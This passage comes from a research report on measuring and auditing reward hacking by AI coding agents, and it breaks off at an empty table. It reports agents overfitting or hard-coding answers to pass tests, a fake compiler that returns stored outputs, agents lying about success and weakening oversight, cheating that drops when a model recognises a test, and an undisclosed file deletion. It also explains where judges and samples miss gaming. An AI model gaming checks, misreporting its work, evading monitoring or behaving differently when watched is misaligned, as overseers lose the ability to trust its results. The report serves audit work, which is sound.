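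Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions misaligned but not reward hacking, because such a solution might be the model's best effort. Their GPT-5 judge flagged 4.5% of Claude Code's submissions as reward hacking, or 25.3% if heuristic solutions are included.

Here, a solution overfits if it relies on something that is true of the tests but not guaranteed by the task, regardless of motive. Sometimes this reliance is clear from the code, as when a program gives up on any input larger than the largest test. It isn't clear when the code is only missing a text conversion. An auditor can therefore keep a strict count of solutions whose code shows that they rely on the tests and a broad count of all wrong solutions that pass.

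### What program repair found first

Researchers met this problem before language models could write code. GenProg, a repair tool from around 2012, deleted and inserted statements in a faulty program until all its tests passed. Gabor and colleagues recount that on a sorting task it produced a program that returned an empty list, because the test only checked whether the output was in order. Another tool, Kali, only deleted statements that might be at fault. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2018) reports that earlier work had found Kali as effective as GenProg.

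Two studies from 2015 made the problem widely known. According to Wu and colleagues, Qi and colleagues reran archived patches and found that some failed the intended checks and others passed but broke the program. Smith and colleagues withheld a second, independent set of tests from the repair tools. In the small programs they studied, repairs produced using stronger tests did better on the independent tests.

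The obvious remedy is to generate more tests after the repair. Le and colleagues measured how well this works on 189 patches from eight tools. Thirty-five professional developers, five per patch, compared the patches with the original developers' fixes and judged 152 incorrect by majority vote. Tests generated by DiffTGen exposed 27 of these, tests generated by Randoop exposed 31, and the two sets together exposed 51, about a third. The paper's conclusion that generated tests expose fewer than a fifth of incorrect patches is true only of DiffTGen.

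*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) later ran newer generators on 381 patches that researchers had labelled as overfitted. These generators exposed 274 of the patches (72%), while DiffTGen exposed 143 (38%). Wu and colleagues caution that the generators differed in several ways, including how long they could search, so the comparison doesn't show which improvement mattered.

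The newer tests also flagged 16 of 257 patches labelled correct. On inspection, ten of those labels were wrong and six of the flags were false alarms, a low false alarm rate of about 2.4%. But both studies had a reference fix that showed what the program should do, which many audits lack. Without one, a generator can produce new inputs but not the right answers to them.

### Stronger tests for SWE-bench

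SWE-bench tasks come with reference fixes, which researchers have used to check coding agents' patches in the same way. Yu and colleagues had a language model write tests for the code that each reference fix affects. The model then wrote plausible but wrong fixes and added a test to catch each one that passed the existing tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) instead ran the agents' patches and the reference fixes on the same inputs and looked for differences. The table shows the results, with the second study's counts as reported by Wu and colleagues. All the patches had passed the official tests.

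| Further check | Patches checked | Rejected or suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, an earlier set of generated tests | 11,041 | 105 (1%) |
| Yu and colleagues' tests | 11,041 | 2,184 (20%) |
| All of the project's own tests | 877 | 68 (8%) |
| Comparison with the reference fix | 877 | 260 (30%) |

With Yu and colleagues' tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it from first place to fifth. The harder tasks in SWE-bench Pro did not have better tests. Agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points on a sample of those tasks, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

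Yu and colleagues call the 2,184 patches incorrect because they failed the new tests, but those tests can be wrong too. The team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests required details of the reference fix that a correct patch need not share. It corrected those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15% of the patches. Two of the researchers also read 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 of the rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. They had no category for valid patches that a test had wrongly rejected, so their reading does little to confirm that the tests are right.

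It can be hard to tell whether a patch is correct, even after comparing it with the reference fix. The comparison flagged 215 patches that the project's own tests had not caught. People inspected 77 of the suspicious patches and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide on the other 51. If the 77 are typical of the 215, between 15% and 31% of all 877 patches are wrong, depending on how many of the undecided patches are wrong.

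Eight of the 22 incorrect patches were wrong because they made changes beyond the reference fix. These changes look more like bugs than like fitting the tests, since adding them would not help a patch pass. The broad count is therefore probably well above the strict one.

### What happens when agents see the tests

Wu and colleagues summarise an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of visible tests. For each of 449 repair tasks, a model wrote tests, and agents wrote patches and then revised them after seeing the results. The table shows how many of the patches that passed the visible tests failed the withheld ones.

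| Model | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (22%) | 64 of 251 (25%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33%) | 71 of 198 (36%) |

The percentages rise only slightly, but most of the additional passes were wrong. Revision gave each model a net gain of 22 passing patches, of which 14 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 13 for GPT-4o failed the withheld tests. That is about 60%, roughly two to three times the error rate among patches that passed at the first attempt. Part of the difference must arise because tasks that need revision are harder, so it isn't a pure measure of overfitting. It still suggests looking at solutions that passed only after repeated test runs, which can be identified from the transcript.

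In EvilGenie, where agents could see most of the tests, Claude Code gave heuristic solutions to 30 of the 145 clear problems (20.7%). Codex gave one and Gemini CLI none. A heuristic solution might try every possibility for small inputs and return a fixed answer, such as zero, for large ones. Claude Code made many quick edits, each followed by a reminder that the tests were failing, and Gabor and colleagues suspect that this encouraged heuristic solutions.

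The 20.7% figure overstates how often heuristics earned an undeserved pass, because 24 of the 30 solutions failed a visible test. People reviewed only 27 solutions in the whole study, so most of those 24 labels must come from the AI judge alone. The other six solutions passed the visible tests, and three of them also passed the held-out tests. Gabor and colleagues drew the held-out tests at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so both sets lacked the inputs that would have exposed the shortcut. These results suggest that such held-out tests catch about half of the heuristics that pass the visible tests, but this estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 81%.

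### Larger programs, larger gaps

*SpecBench* uses visible tests that check each feature separately and held-out tests that combine features in ways the instructions already require. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group the rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The 30 tasks range from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000).

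Every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. In one database task, an agent wrote separate code for each feature. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because the separate pieces of code could not share information.

Zhao and colleagues report that the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, though the body of the paper gives 27. This figure describes the 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, not the typical run. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

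One of the largest gaps came from a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the visible test programs and returned outputs the agent had stored in advance, instead of translating the programs into instructions a computer can run. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that chose between versions kept the fake one because it scored higher on the visible tests. In the five-form classification this is hard-coding, since anyone who opened the file would see the table of stored outputs. Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare compared with features that failed to work together.

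Even an honest solution can have a gap, because combining features is harder than building each one, and an honest programmer fixes the bugs that the visible tests reveal and leaves the ones they don't. Zhao and colleagues argue that an honest solution should have no gap, because the held-out tests add no new requirements. But when they added combined tests to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to nine, while the gap on the compiler task rose by 25 points. They conclude that some combinations are difficult. The gap is therefore an upper limit on overfitting, and the actual amount may be much lower.

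### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A project's maintainers can also judge passing solutions. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the official tests. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or a model. Even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing, METR concludes that they would reject about half of the passing patches.

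The adjustment comes from 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many rejections were probably over finishing touches. METR treats 68% as the best achievable score, so a model gets 50% if maintainers accept 34% of its patches.

Half is also too high an estimate of overfitting. The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code or was badly written. The last reason has nothing to do with fitting the tests.

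METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) separates these reasons in a much smaller sample. Reviewers read 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found none ready to merge. Four had passed the maintainers' tests, and only one of those got the core function wrong. The other three lacked tests or documentation, or had similar faults.

Neither study includes a figure for how long a review takes, although the maintainers in METR's 2026 study recorded their review times. In the 2025 study, reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch fit to merge. That estimate is for repair, but anyone who repairs a patch first has to understand what is wrong with it.

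### Why each verdict takes so much work

Judging a patch is fairly quick when the reviewer has a reference fix and the change is small. In Le and colleagues' study, 35 developers each spent up to an hour and made 945 judgements in all, an average of at most about two minutes and 13 seconds per judgement. The developers were also fairly reliable. On the 152 patches that the majority judged incorrect, at least 85% of the individual votes agreed, though this slightly overstates their reliability because each vote helped to decide the majority.

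Even under these conditions, all five developers agreed on only 118 of the 189 patches (62%). Le and colleagues later asked 11 people who had disagreed with a majority to look again, without telling them why. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answers. A second look can correct some mistakes, but it takes more time, and people had already spent longer on the patches they disagreed about.

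Without a reference fix, the reviewer has to work out what the program should do and think of an input on which it fails. Reviewers can miss such an input, as most did with the holiday program when they never asked what would happen if the number of days was negative. A failing input is better evidence than an opinion because anyone can run it, but even an input doesn't always show that a program is wrong. The people who could not decide on 51 patches had an input on which each patch and its reference fix behaved differently, but the instructions could be too vague to show which behaviour was right.

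A language model can write the extra tests at low cost. Yu and colleagues paid $4.98 for each task whose tests they strengthened, and the same tests work for every attempt at that task. In a run of 10,000 episodes with eight attempts per task, strengthening the tests for half of the 1,250 tasks would cost about $3,100. Human review becomes the main expense again once the tests start rejecting solutions. If half of the episodes pass and the new tests reject a fifth of those, people must review 1,000 rejections.

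A patch that the tests reject is not necessarily wrong. Wu and colleagues describe a benchmark of 619 tasks on which generated tests had to accept every correct patch in a sample and reject every wrong one. The best generator achieved this on only 9% of the tasks. On 59%, its tests met the much easier standard of failing on the faulty program and passing on the reference fix. Tests written by human developers have a similar weakness. OpenAI notes that tests from real projects can be too strict for this purpose because developers wrote them to check one particular change.

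### What held-out tests reveal about a whole run

A team that only needs to know whether overfitting is increasing can avoid most of this work. Suppose it runs held-out tests on 1,000 passing solutions from early in training and 1,000 from later, and the share that fails rises from 15% to 20%. The difference has a 95% margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Nobody has to read an episode, and the computer time costs little.

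This result does not show which solutions are overfitted. About 200 of the later solutions fail, about 50 more than would have failed at the earlier rate. A reviewer who picks a failure at random therefore has roughly a one-in-four chance of finding one of the additional failures, which will look much like the others. The increase might also come from harder tasks or longer programs, so the team should compare attempts at the same tasks.

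A single failure is weak evidence in EvilGenie too, where four of the 14 solutions that failed only held-out tests were honest attempts.

Comparing averages also can't reveal a fault that neither set of tests checks for. Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that a Claude model wrote under human supervision, passes a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. On *SpecBench* it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so holding back part of it would not have revealed this fault.

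### Inputs for the ranking

The table gives values for both the strict and the broad count.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, strict count | 1.4% of episodes | Gabor and colleagues, 6 of 435 |
| Prevalence, broad count | 20% of passing solutions | Yu and colleagues |
| Sensitivity, reviewer with only the code and instructions | 21% | Stand-in from Braz and colleagues' negative-holidays flaw |
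| Sensitivity, reviewer with a reference fix | 85% | Calculated from Le and colleagues |
| Sensitivity, held-out tests from the same source | 50% | Gabor and colleagues, 3 of 6 |
| Sensitivity, new tests based on a reference fix | 72% | *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, 274 of 381 |
| False alarm rate, held-out tests, strict count | 1% | Gabor and colleagues, 4 of 394 |
| Flagged solutions that reviewers can confirm as wrong | 29% | Wu and colleagues, 22 of 77 |
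| Human time without new tests | 60 minutes per episode | Assumption |
| Human time with a failing test | 20 minutes per flagged episode | Assumption |

The strict prevalence includes only heuristic solutions that passed the visible tests. It is 4.1% for Claude Code and zero for the other two agents, so it depends heavily on the model. The broad prevalence could be as low as 15% without the 53 tasks whose tests are too strict. It is also a share of passing solutions, so multiplying it by the pass rate gives the share of all episodes.

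The 72% may be optimistic for coding agents because it comes from older tools that mostly made small repairs. Le and colleagues' two generators also exposed only a third of the incorrect patches in their sample. An hour per episode is enough to understand the task and try a few new inputs. Twenty minutes is enough to decide whether the instructions cover an input that has already failed, but not to show that the agent relied on the tests. To show that for the strict count, an auditor will often have to read the transcript as well.

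## Where gaming concentrates and how to aim the sample

A single prevalence figure for each form of gaming hides large differences. Gabor and colleagues found that every overfitted solution that passed the visible tests came from one of the three agents. An auditor who divided their reading equally among the agents would have used two-thirds of it on agents with no such solutions. Rates also vary with the task, the setting and whether the model classifies the situation as a test.

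### Differences between models

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It scores each of 20 models by the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the same benchmark. The last column shows how many random episodes a reviewer who misses nothing would have to read for a 95% chance of finding a case of cheating.

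| Model | Runs with cheating | Episodes to read |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 271 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 |

The low rates are based on very few cases. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, which makes at least 125 runs per model, and 0.8% of 125 is one run. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the required sample could range from 37 to 249 episodes.

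The benchmark also counts behavior outside the five forms. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

A team can't guess a model's rate from how capable it is, because the studies Rogero compares disagree. *SpecBench* found less gaming in more capable models. Cursor's audit and *ImpossibleBench* mostly found more, though OpenAI's GPT models were an exception in one and Anthropic's Claude models in the other. Training seems to matter more than capability. Thaman compared two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on identical tasks, and the one trained with more reinforcement learning gamed them far more often. If that holds generally, the rate may rise during a training run, and a sample from the first week would be a poor guide to the rate in the last.

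### Differences between tasks and settings

The same model can game one set of tasks much more often than another. In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 gamed 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench but only 0.7% on HCAST, another of METR's task collections. At those rates, a reviewer who never misses a case would need to check nine RE-Bench runs to have a 95% chance of finding one, but 427 HCAST runs.

Gaming can also concentrate in a few tasks within one benchmark. On a benchmark that peralice helps to develop, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs. Nearly all of the cheating came from two environments, and the rate in most others was close to zero. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often on that benchmark, although Gray Swan scored the two models equally. A comparison of models therefore holds only for the tasks used to make it.

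Published cheating rates for similar tasks can differ a hundredfold. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts individually. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Kouremetis contrasts this with two earlier audits, in which NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. NIST's figure is lower partly because it includes failed attempts, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. An auditor would plan to read 998 episodes to find one case using NIST's figure, but only seven using Kouremetis's.

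Agents working outside benchmarks usually have no score to game, but they can still mislead the people they work for. Rogero describes an August 2026 study of real coding sessions by Transluce, a research organisation. The study looked for agents that lied about their success or weakened the monitoring and review of their work. Both were common, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. At a rate of 2%, even a perfect reviewer would need to check 149 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such case.

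### Models that recognise a test

Gaming may also depend on whether the model believes someone is measuring its behaviour. In an environment where Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated, peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%.

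The experiment used one environment, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other tasks. But if newer models behave better whenever they recognise a test, benchmarks underestimate how often they game ordinary work. peralice suspects something like this, because Fable 5.2 seemed to exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 when the task didn't resemble a trap.

Nobody has published a factor that would correct for this. Anthropic's reviewers examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

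An audit that samples episodes after they finish avoids part of the problem, because the model can't single out the ones someone will read and behave better in them. Trap tasks lack this protection, so finding no gaming in them is weaker evidence than finding none in the run itself.

### Random and stratified samples

The methods below are easiest to compare on one invented run of 10,000 episodes, 100 of which contain gaming. Gaming occurs in 80 of the 2,000 episodes on hard tasks (4%) and in 20 of the other 8,000 (0.25%). Reviewers take half an hour per episode, and we assume for now that they miss no gaming.

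With a simple random sample, the team needs to read 299 episodes, which takes about 150 hours, for a 95% chance of finding a case. The 210 episodes that three people can read in a week give an 88% chance, along with an estimate of the overall rate that has a margin of error of about 1.35 percentage points. The team doesn't need to know where the gaming is to draw this sample.

In a stratified sample, the team divides the episodes into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. It should read more from a group that is large or whose episodes vary more. Neyman allocation, the standard rule, makes each group's share of the reading proportional to:

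W × √(p(1 − p))

Here W is the group's share of the run and p is its prevalence. The result is 0.039 for the hard tasks and 0.040 for the others, so the team should read about 105 episodes from each group. This raises the team's chance of finding a case from 88% to 99% and shrinks the margin of error on the overall rate to 1.07 points. A simple random sample would need 332 episodes to be as precise.

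When the team combines the results, it has to weight each group's rate by that group's share of the run, which gives 20% × 4% + 80% × 0.25% = 1%. Adding the expected cases, 4.2 among the hard tasks and 0.3 among the others, and dividing by the sample size of 210 would give 2.1%, about twice the true rate.

The benefit depends on how much the groups differ and how well the team can predict those differences. Ameur and colleagues simulated audits in which the best possible allocation reduced the variance of the estimate by only about 7% compared with uniform sampling. Auditors don't know that allocation in advance, so they also tested a version that learned it from a random pilot sample. With 20,000 episodes, this version gave almost no improvement, and even with 500,000 it achieved only about three-quarters of the possible reduction. For most teams, a rough division by task difficulty or stage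 of training is enough. Every group should get some readings, even if it seems clean, because the division rests on a guess about where gaming occurs.

### Samples aimed at suspicious signs

If the team only wants to find a case, it can start with the episodes most likely to contain one. Dubois and colleagues suggest several places to look besides very short successes, including extreme scores, results just above the pass mark, tasks on which repeated attempts scored very differently, and hard tasks that a model solved while failing easier ones.

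Suppose 300 episodes in the invented run are successes with very few steps, and 30 of these are gamed. The team needs to read only 29 of the 300 for a 95% chance of finding a gamed one. That takes about 15 hours instead of 150.

To spot out-of-order success, auditors need to know how difficult each task is. If an agent fails eight of ten tasks that take people 15 minutes but solves one that takes them two days, the transcript of the long task is worth reading. The success may be genuine, since models find some things easy that people find hard, but checking it takes half an hour. In training, where a model attempts each task several times, one high score among seven zeros is a similar sign. This pattern can come from an honest model getting lucky or from a model that has just found a trick.

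Auditors can use a confirmed case to decide where to look next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. If neighbours act independently, an auditor who has found one cheat in such a network would have a 97% chance of finding another by reading the work of six of its neighbours. Among agents without a cheating neighbour, the auditor would have to read the work of 149 to have a 95% chance.

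Vaid also found that 34% of agents still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem (70%, compared with 32% of agents who had seen an empty record). The auditor should therefore check these agents' later tasks too. In ordinary training, episodes don't exchange messages, so the nearest equivalent of a neighbour is another attempt at the same task.

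Targeted reading finds only gaming that shows the sign the team chose to look for. In the invented run, 70 of the 100 gamed episodes are not short successes, so the team could read all 300 suspicious episodes without learning that those 70 exist. A search for short episodes would also have missed Claude Opus 4.6's decryption of a BrowseComp answer and Claude Mythos Preview's search for a lucky measurement, because both left very long logs.

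### A judge that screens and people who check

In a two-stage audit, an AI judge examines every episode. People then read the episodes it flags, which make up most of their reading, and a random sample of the rest.

Suppose the judge flags 70% of gamed episodes and 5% of honest ones. In the invented run, that means 70 gamed episodes and 495 honest ones. If the team only wants to find one case, it can stop after checking about 23 flags, which takes 12 hours. To measure how much gaming there is, it checks all 565 flags, which takes 283 hours, and then reads 5% of the 9,435 unflagged episodes. Those 472 episodes take another 236 hours.

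The judge missed 30 gamed episodes, so the 5% sample should contain one or two of them. Each one the reviewers find counts as 20, because every unflagged episode had a one in 20 chance of selection. If they find two, the team estimates 40 misses and 110 gamed episodes in all. If they find none, which happens about one time in five, they can still be 95% confident that the judge missed no more than about 60.

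We can't tell from the 70 confirmed cases whether the judge missed 30 others or 3,000, so those 236 hours are worth keeping even though they yield so few cases.

The random share becomes more important once the team acts on what the judge finds. Suppose a run contains 50 episodes of a blatant form of gaming, of which the judge catches 70%, and 50 of a subtle form, of which it catches 10%. The team confirms 40 cases, repairs the flaw behind the blatant form and trains again. If nothing else changes, the team confirms only five cases in the next run. Confirmed cases have dropped by 88%, although gaming has only halved. A random 5% of the unflagged episodes has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 45 subtle cases that the judge missed.

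Kouremetis found that stern instructions not to cheat lowered the average tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more than before. The instructions also shifted the remaining cheating from web searches towards probing the evaluation's own infrastructure, so an auditor who looked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

### Why one error rate doesn't fit every model

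A team that corrects every model's results with one average error rate can rank the models wrongly, as happened in Ameur and colleagues' simulations. In an invented example, agent A has short episodes and games 10% of them, and the judge catches 90% of those cases. Agent B has long episodes and games 15% of them, and the judge catches 40%. The judge raises no false alarms, so it flags 9% of A's episodes and 6% of B's. If the team divides both by the judge's average sensitivity of 65%, it estimates that A games 13.8% of its episodes and B 9.2%. Agent A then looks worse than B, although it games less often. Sampling more episodes would not fix the ranking and would make it look more certain.

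A random audit of each agent repairs this. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

corrected rate = flag rate + (missed cases − false alarms) / episodes read

Missed cases and false alarms here are the judge's errors in the random sample. Suppose each agent has 1,000 episodes and people read a random 120 from each. They might find one missed case for A and 11 for B. The corrected rates are then 9% + 1/120, or 9.8%, for A and 6% + 11/120, or 15.2%, for B, which puts the two agents back in the correct order. B's figure has a margin of about five points, so the team would need to read more episodes before relying on a difference this small.

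Ameur and colleagues use a more general version, which also covers audits that read some kinds of episode more often than others:

estimate = average over all episodes of m + (R/φ) × (Y − m)

For each episode, m is a prediction from the judge's verdict and features such as length. Y is the human verdict, R is 1 if someone read the episode and 0 otherwise, and φ is the chance that someone reads it. A bad prediction makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the readings correct the error on average. The method fails if φ is zero for any group of episodes, since no reading can then correct the predictions for that group. A two-stage audit therefore also reads a random share of the unflagged episodes, so φ is 1 for flagged episodes and 0.05 for the rest.

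In the simulation with four agents, the audited estimates produced the right ranking with high probability, while correcting with one average error rate never did. The nominal 95% intervals from the audited estimates contained the true rate about 94 to 95% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the average-rate correction.

The 12% figure comes from a separate simulation, which tested whether measuring the judge's error rates separately in 48 groups of episodes could replace the audit. The groups were based on episode length, task type and number of tool calls. With 600 human-labelled episodes, the groups with enough labels covered only 21% of the episodes of interest, and the average error was 18.8 percentage points. With 4,800 labels, the error was still 7.7 points. A random audit of 12% of the episodes kept the average error at about two points, regardless of how many labels the team had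 already collected.

These results assume that the human verdicts are right, because the audit corrects the judge's errors but not the reviewers'. If reviewers recognise only 59% of gaming, as with the security flaws in the holiday program, the corrected rate for agent B would be about 9% instead of 15%.

Wide intervals also limit how precisely models can be ranked. Ameur and colleagues recommend giving each model a range of possible ranks. In 1,000 simulations where the data could not determine each agent's exact rate, these ranges always contained every true rank, while ranking agents by the midpoints of their intervals never produced a fully correct order. Applied to Gray Swan's figures, this approach would leave the order of several low-scoring models undecided.

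### Stopping early

Reviewers rarely wait until the end to look at their results. If they only need to know whether gaming is present, they can stop at the first confirmed case without a statistical penalty. At a prevalence of 1%, a team that plans for 299 episodes will read about 95 on average. But it can't use the stopping point to estimate the rate. Dividing one case by the number of episodes read gives 4.6% on average, nearly five times the true figure, because early finds produce very high estimates.

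Estimating a rate while looking at the results repeatedly is harder. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate at one planned look. With ten evenly spaced looks, the chance that at least one interval misses it is about 19%. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits with a look after every episode, up to 3,000 episodes. The ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the audits.

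Their alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. It works like a bet against each possible rate. In a simple version, the auditor tests a rate of 1% by starting with an imaginary stake of 1. Each gamed episode multiplies the stake by 5.95, and each honest one by 0.95. If the true rate is 1%, these changes cancel out on average, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An auditor who finds two gamed episodes among the first ten has a stake of 23.5 and can rule out 1%. Each interval contains the rates that the auditor has not yet ruled out. The full method combines bets that the tested rate is too high with bets that it is too low. In 99.5% of the simulated audits, all of its intervals contained the true rate.

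Ameur and colleagues report that the confidence sequence was wider on average than the ordinary interval at the final look. How much wider depends on the method. A common type based on the normal distribution is about 55% wider even at the sample size it is tuned for, so the team has to read about 2.4 times as many episodes for the same precision. Estimating a 1% rate to within half a percentage point would take about 3,650 episodes instead of 1,522. The extra reading is worthwhile only if the team might stop early or doesn't know in advance how long it can continue.

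The guarantee also requires a stable rate, so the model must stay the same and tasks must be drawn independently. A model in training changes after every round, so a sequence can cover one saved version but not the whole run.

### Reading everything with AI judges

An AI judge costs so little that a team could have it read every episode instead of sampling. Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added little to what their AI judge caught. Reading every episode is especially useful when gaming is rare. If only five of 10,000 episodes are gamed, a week's random sample of 210 has a 10% chance of including one, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 4,500 human readings, or 2,250 hours. A judge with 70% sensitivity that reads all 10,000 will almost certainly flag at least one of the five. If its false alarm rate is 5%, people will then have about 500 flags to check, which takes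 250 hours.

That argument is hard to rebut when the goal is to find cases. But someone still has to check a sample to find out what the judge misses. The judge's error rates on an earlier model or a different kind of task may no longer apply, as the invented agents showed.

Judges could be used to check one another. Ameur and colleagues show that the error rates of three judges can be calculated from their verdicts alone, without human labels, if each judge does better than chance and their mistakes are independent. But real judges tend to make the same mistakes, as the three best judges in TRACE probably did. In the simulations, the average error of the three-judge method rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' mistakes became more alike. With a random human audit of 10% of episodes, the average error stayed at or below one point.

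In the run with five gamed episodes, a 5% sample of the unflagged episodes will probably include none of the one or two gamed episodes the judge missed, so the team has to measure the judge's sensitivity with planted cases. The random sample can still reveal a form of gaming that nobody thought to plant, but only if that form is common enough to appear in a few hundred episodes.

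## The ranking and how far it holds

The table ranks the five forms by audit time in three ways. In the 1% columns, every form is equally common, so the differences show only how hard each form is to detect. The next two columns use the prevalence measured in studies, so they are closer to the time an auditor would spend. The last column gives the human time still needed after the best automatic check has run on every episode.

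| Form | Prevalence (measured) | Sensitivity (borrowed) | Minutes per episode (assumed) | Episodes at 1% | Hours at 1% | Episodes at measured prevalence | Hours at measured prevalence | Human time after best check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding | 0.9% | 82% | 10 | 364 | 61 | 405 | 68 | 30 minutes |
| Scorer tampering | 1.2% | 82% | 30 | 364 | 182 | 303 | 152 | 15 minutes |
| Answer retrieval | 3.9% | 70% | 30 | 427 | 214 | 109 | 55 | 20 minutes |
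| Measurement gaming | 11.2% | 46% | 30 | 650 | 325 | 57 | 29 | 1 hour |
| Test overfitting, strict count | 1.4% | 21% | 60 | 1,426 | 1,426 | 1,018 | 1,018 | 5 hours |
| Test overfitting, broad count | 20% | 21% | 60 | 1,426 | 1,426 | 70 | 70 | 3 hours |
| Answers recalled from training | Unknown | 0% from actions alone | 30 | No number is enough | – | – | – | No check exists |

"Measured" means a study counted this form in the work of AI systems. "Borrowed" means the figure comes from a different kind of reviewer or fault. All the sensitivities are borrowed, because no study has counted how often people recognise these forms in random transcripts. The figures for hard-coding, tampering and retrieval come from AI judges, and those for measurement gaming and overfitting come from people who looked for security flaws in code. The reading times are assumptions. Nobody has measured how often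 human readers raise false alarms either, so the hours in the columns before the last one exclude false alarms.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, advises against pooling different mechanisms of gaming into one rate and asks researchers to state their unit of analysis. The prevalences in this ranking have different units. The prevalence of measurement gaming is a share of programs submitted on tasks that reward speed, the broad count of overfitting is a share of passing solutions, and the other prevalences are shares of episodes.

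### One row in full

Answer retrieval occurs in 3.9% of episodes, and the reviewer recognises 70% of cases. A random episode therefore leads to a catch with probability 0.039 × 0.70 = 0.0273, and the number of episodes is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0273) = 108.2

The team rounds this up to 109 episodes, which take 54.5 hours at half an hour each. At a prevalence of 1%, the same calculation gives 427 episodes and 213.5 hours.

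If an AI judge reads every episode first, people only need to check its flags. In a run of 10,000 episodes, a judge with 70% sensitivity and a 16% false alarm rate would flag 273 of the 390 gamed episodes and about 1,538 honest ones. Only 15.1% of its flags are real, so the number of flags to check is:

flags = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.151) = 18.3

Nineteen flags at ten minutes each take 3.2 hours.

A filter that searches the logs can do better. In Dan and colleagues' run with the network open, 32 episodes contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 of those downloaded the task's own repository. If every such download counts as retrieval, 78% of the flags from a filter for code-hosting sites are real, and a reviewer needs to check only two, which takes 20 minutes. But this filter would miss an answer in a local file, and other filters may be much less precise. At the hit rate of Kim and colleagues' search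 rules, 31 in 546, a reviewer would have to check 52 flags, which takes almost nine hours.

### What the checks leave for people to do

The next table gives the same calculation for every form, at measured prevalence. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise the gaming whenever they open a real flag. If they recognised only 59% of cases, as in the holiday-program experiment, the hours would roughly double for most forms.

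| Form and check | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Real flags | Flags to check | Minutes per flag (assumed) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
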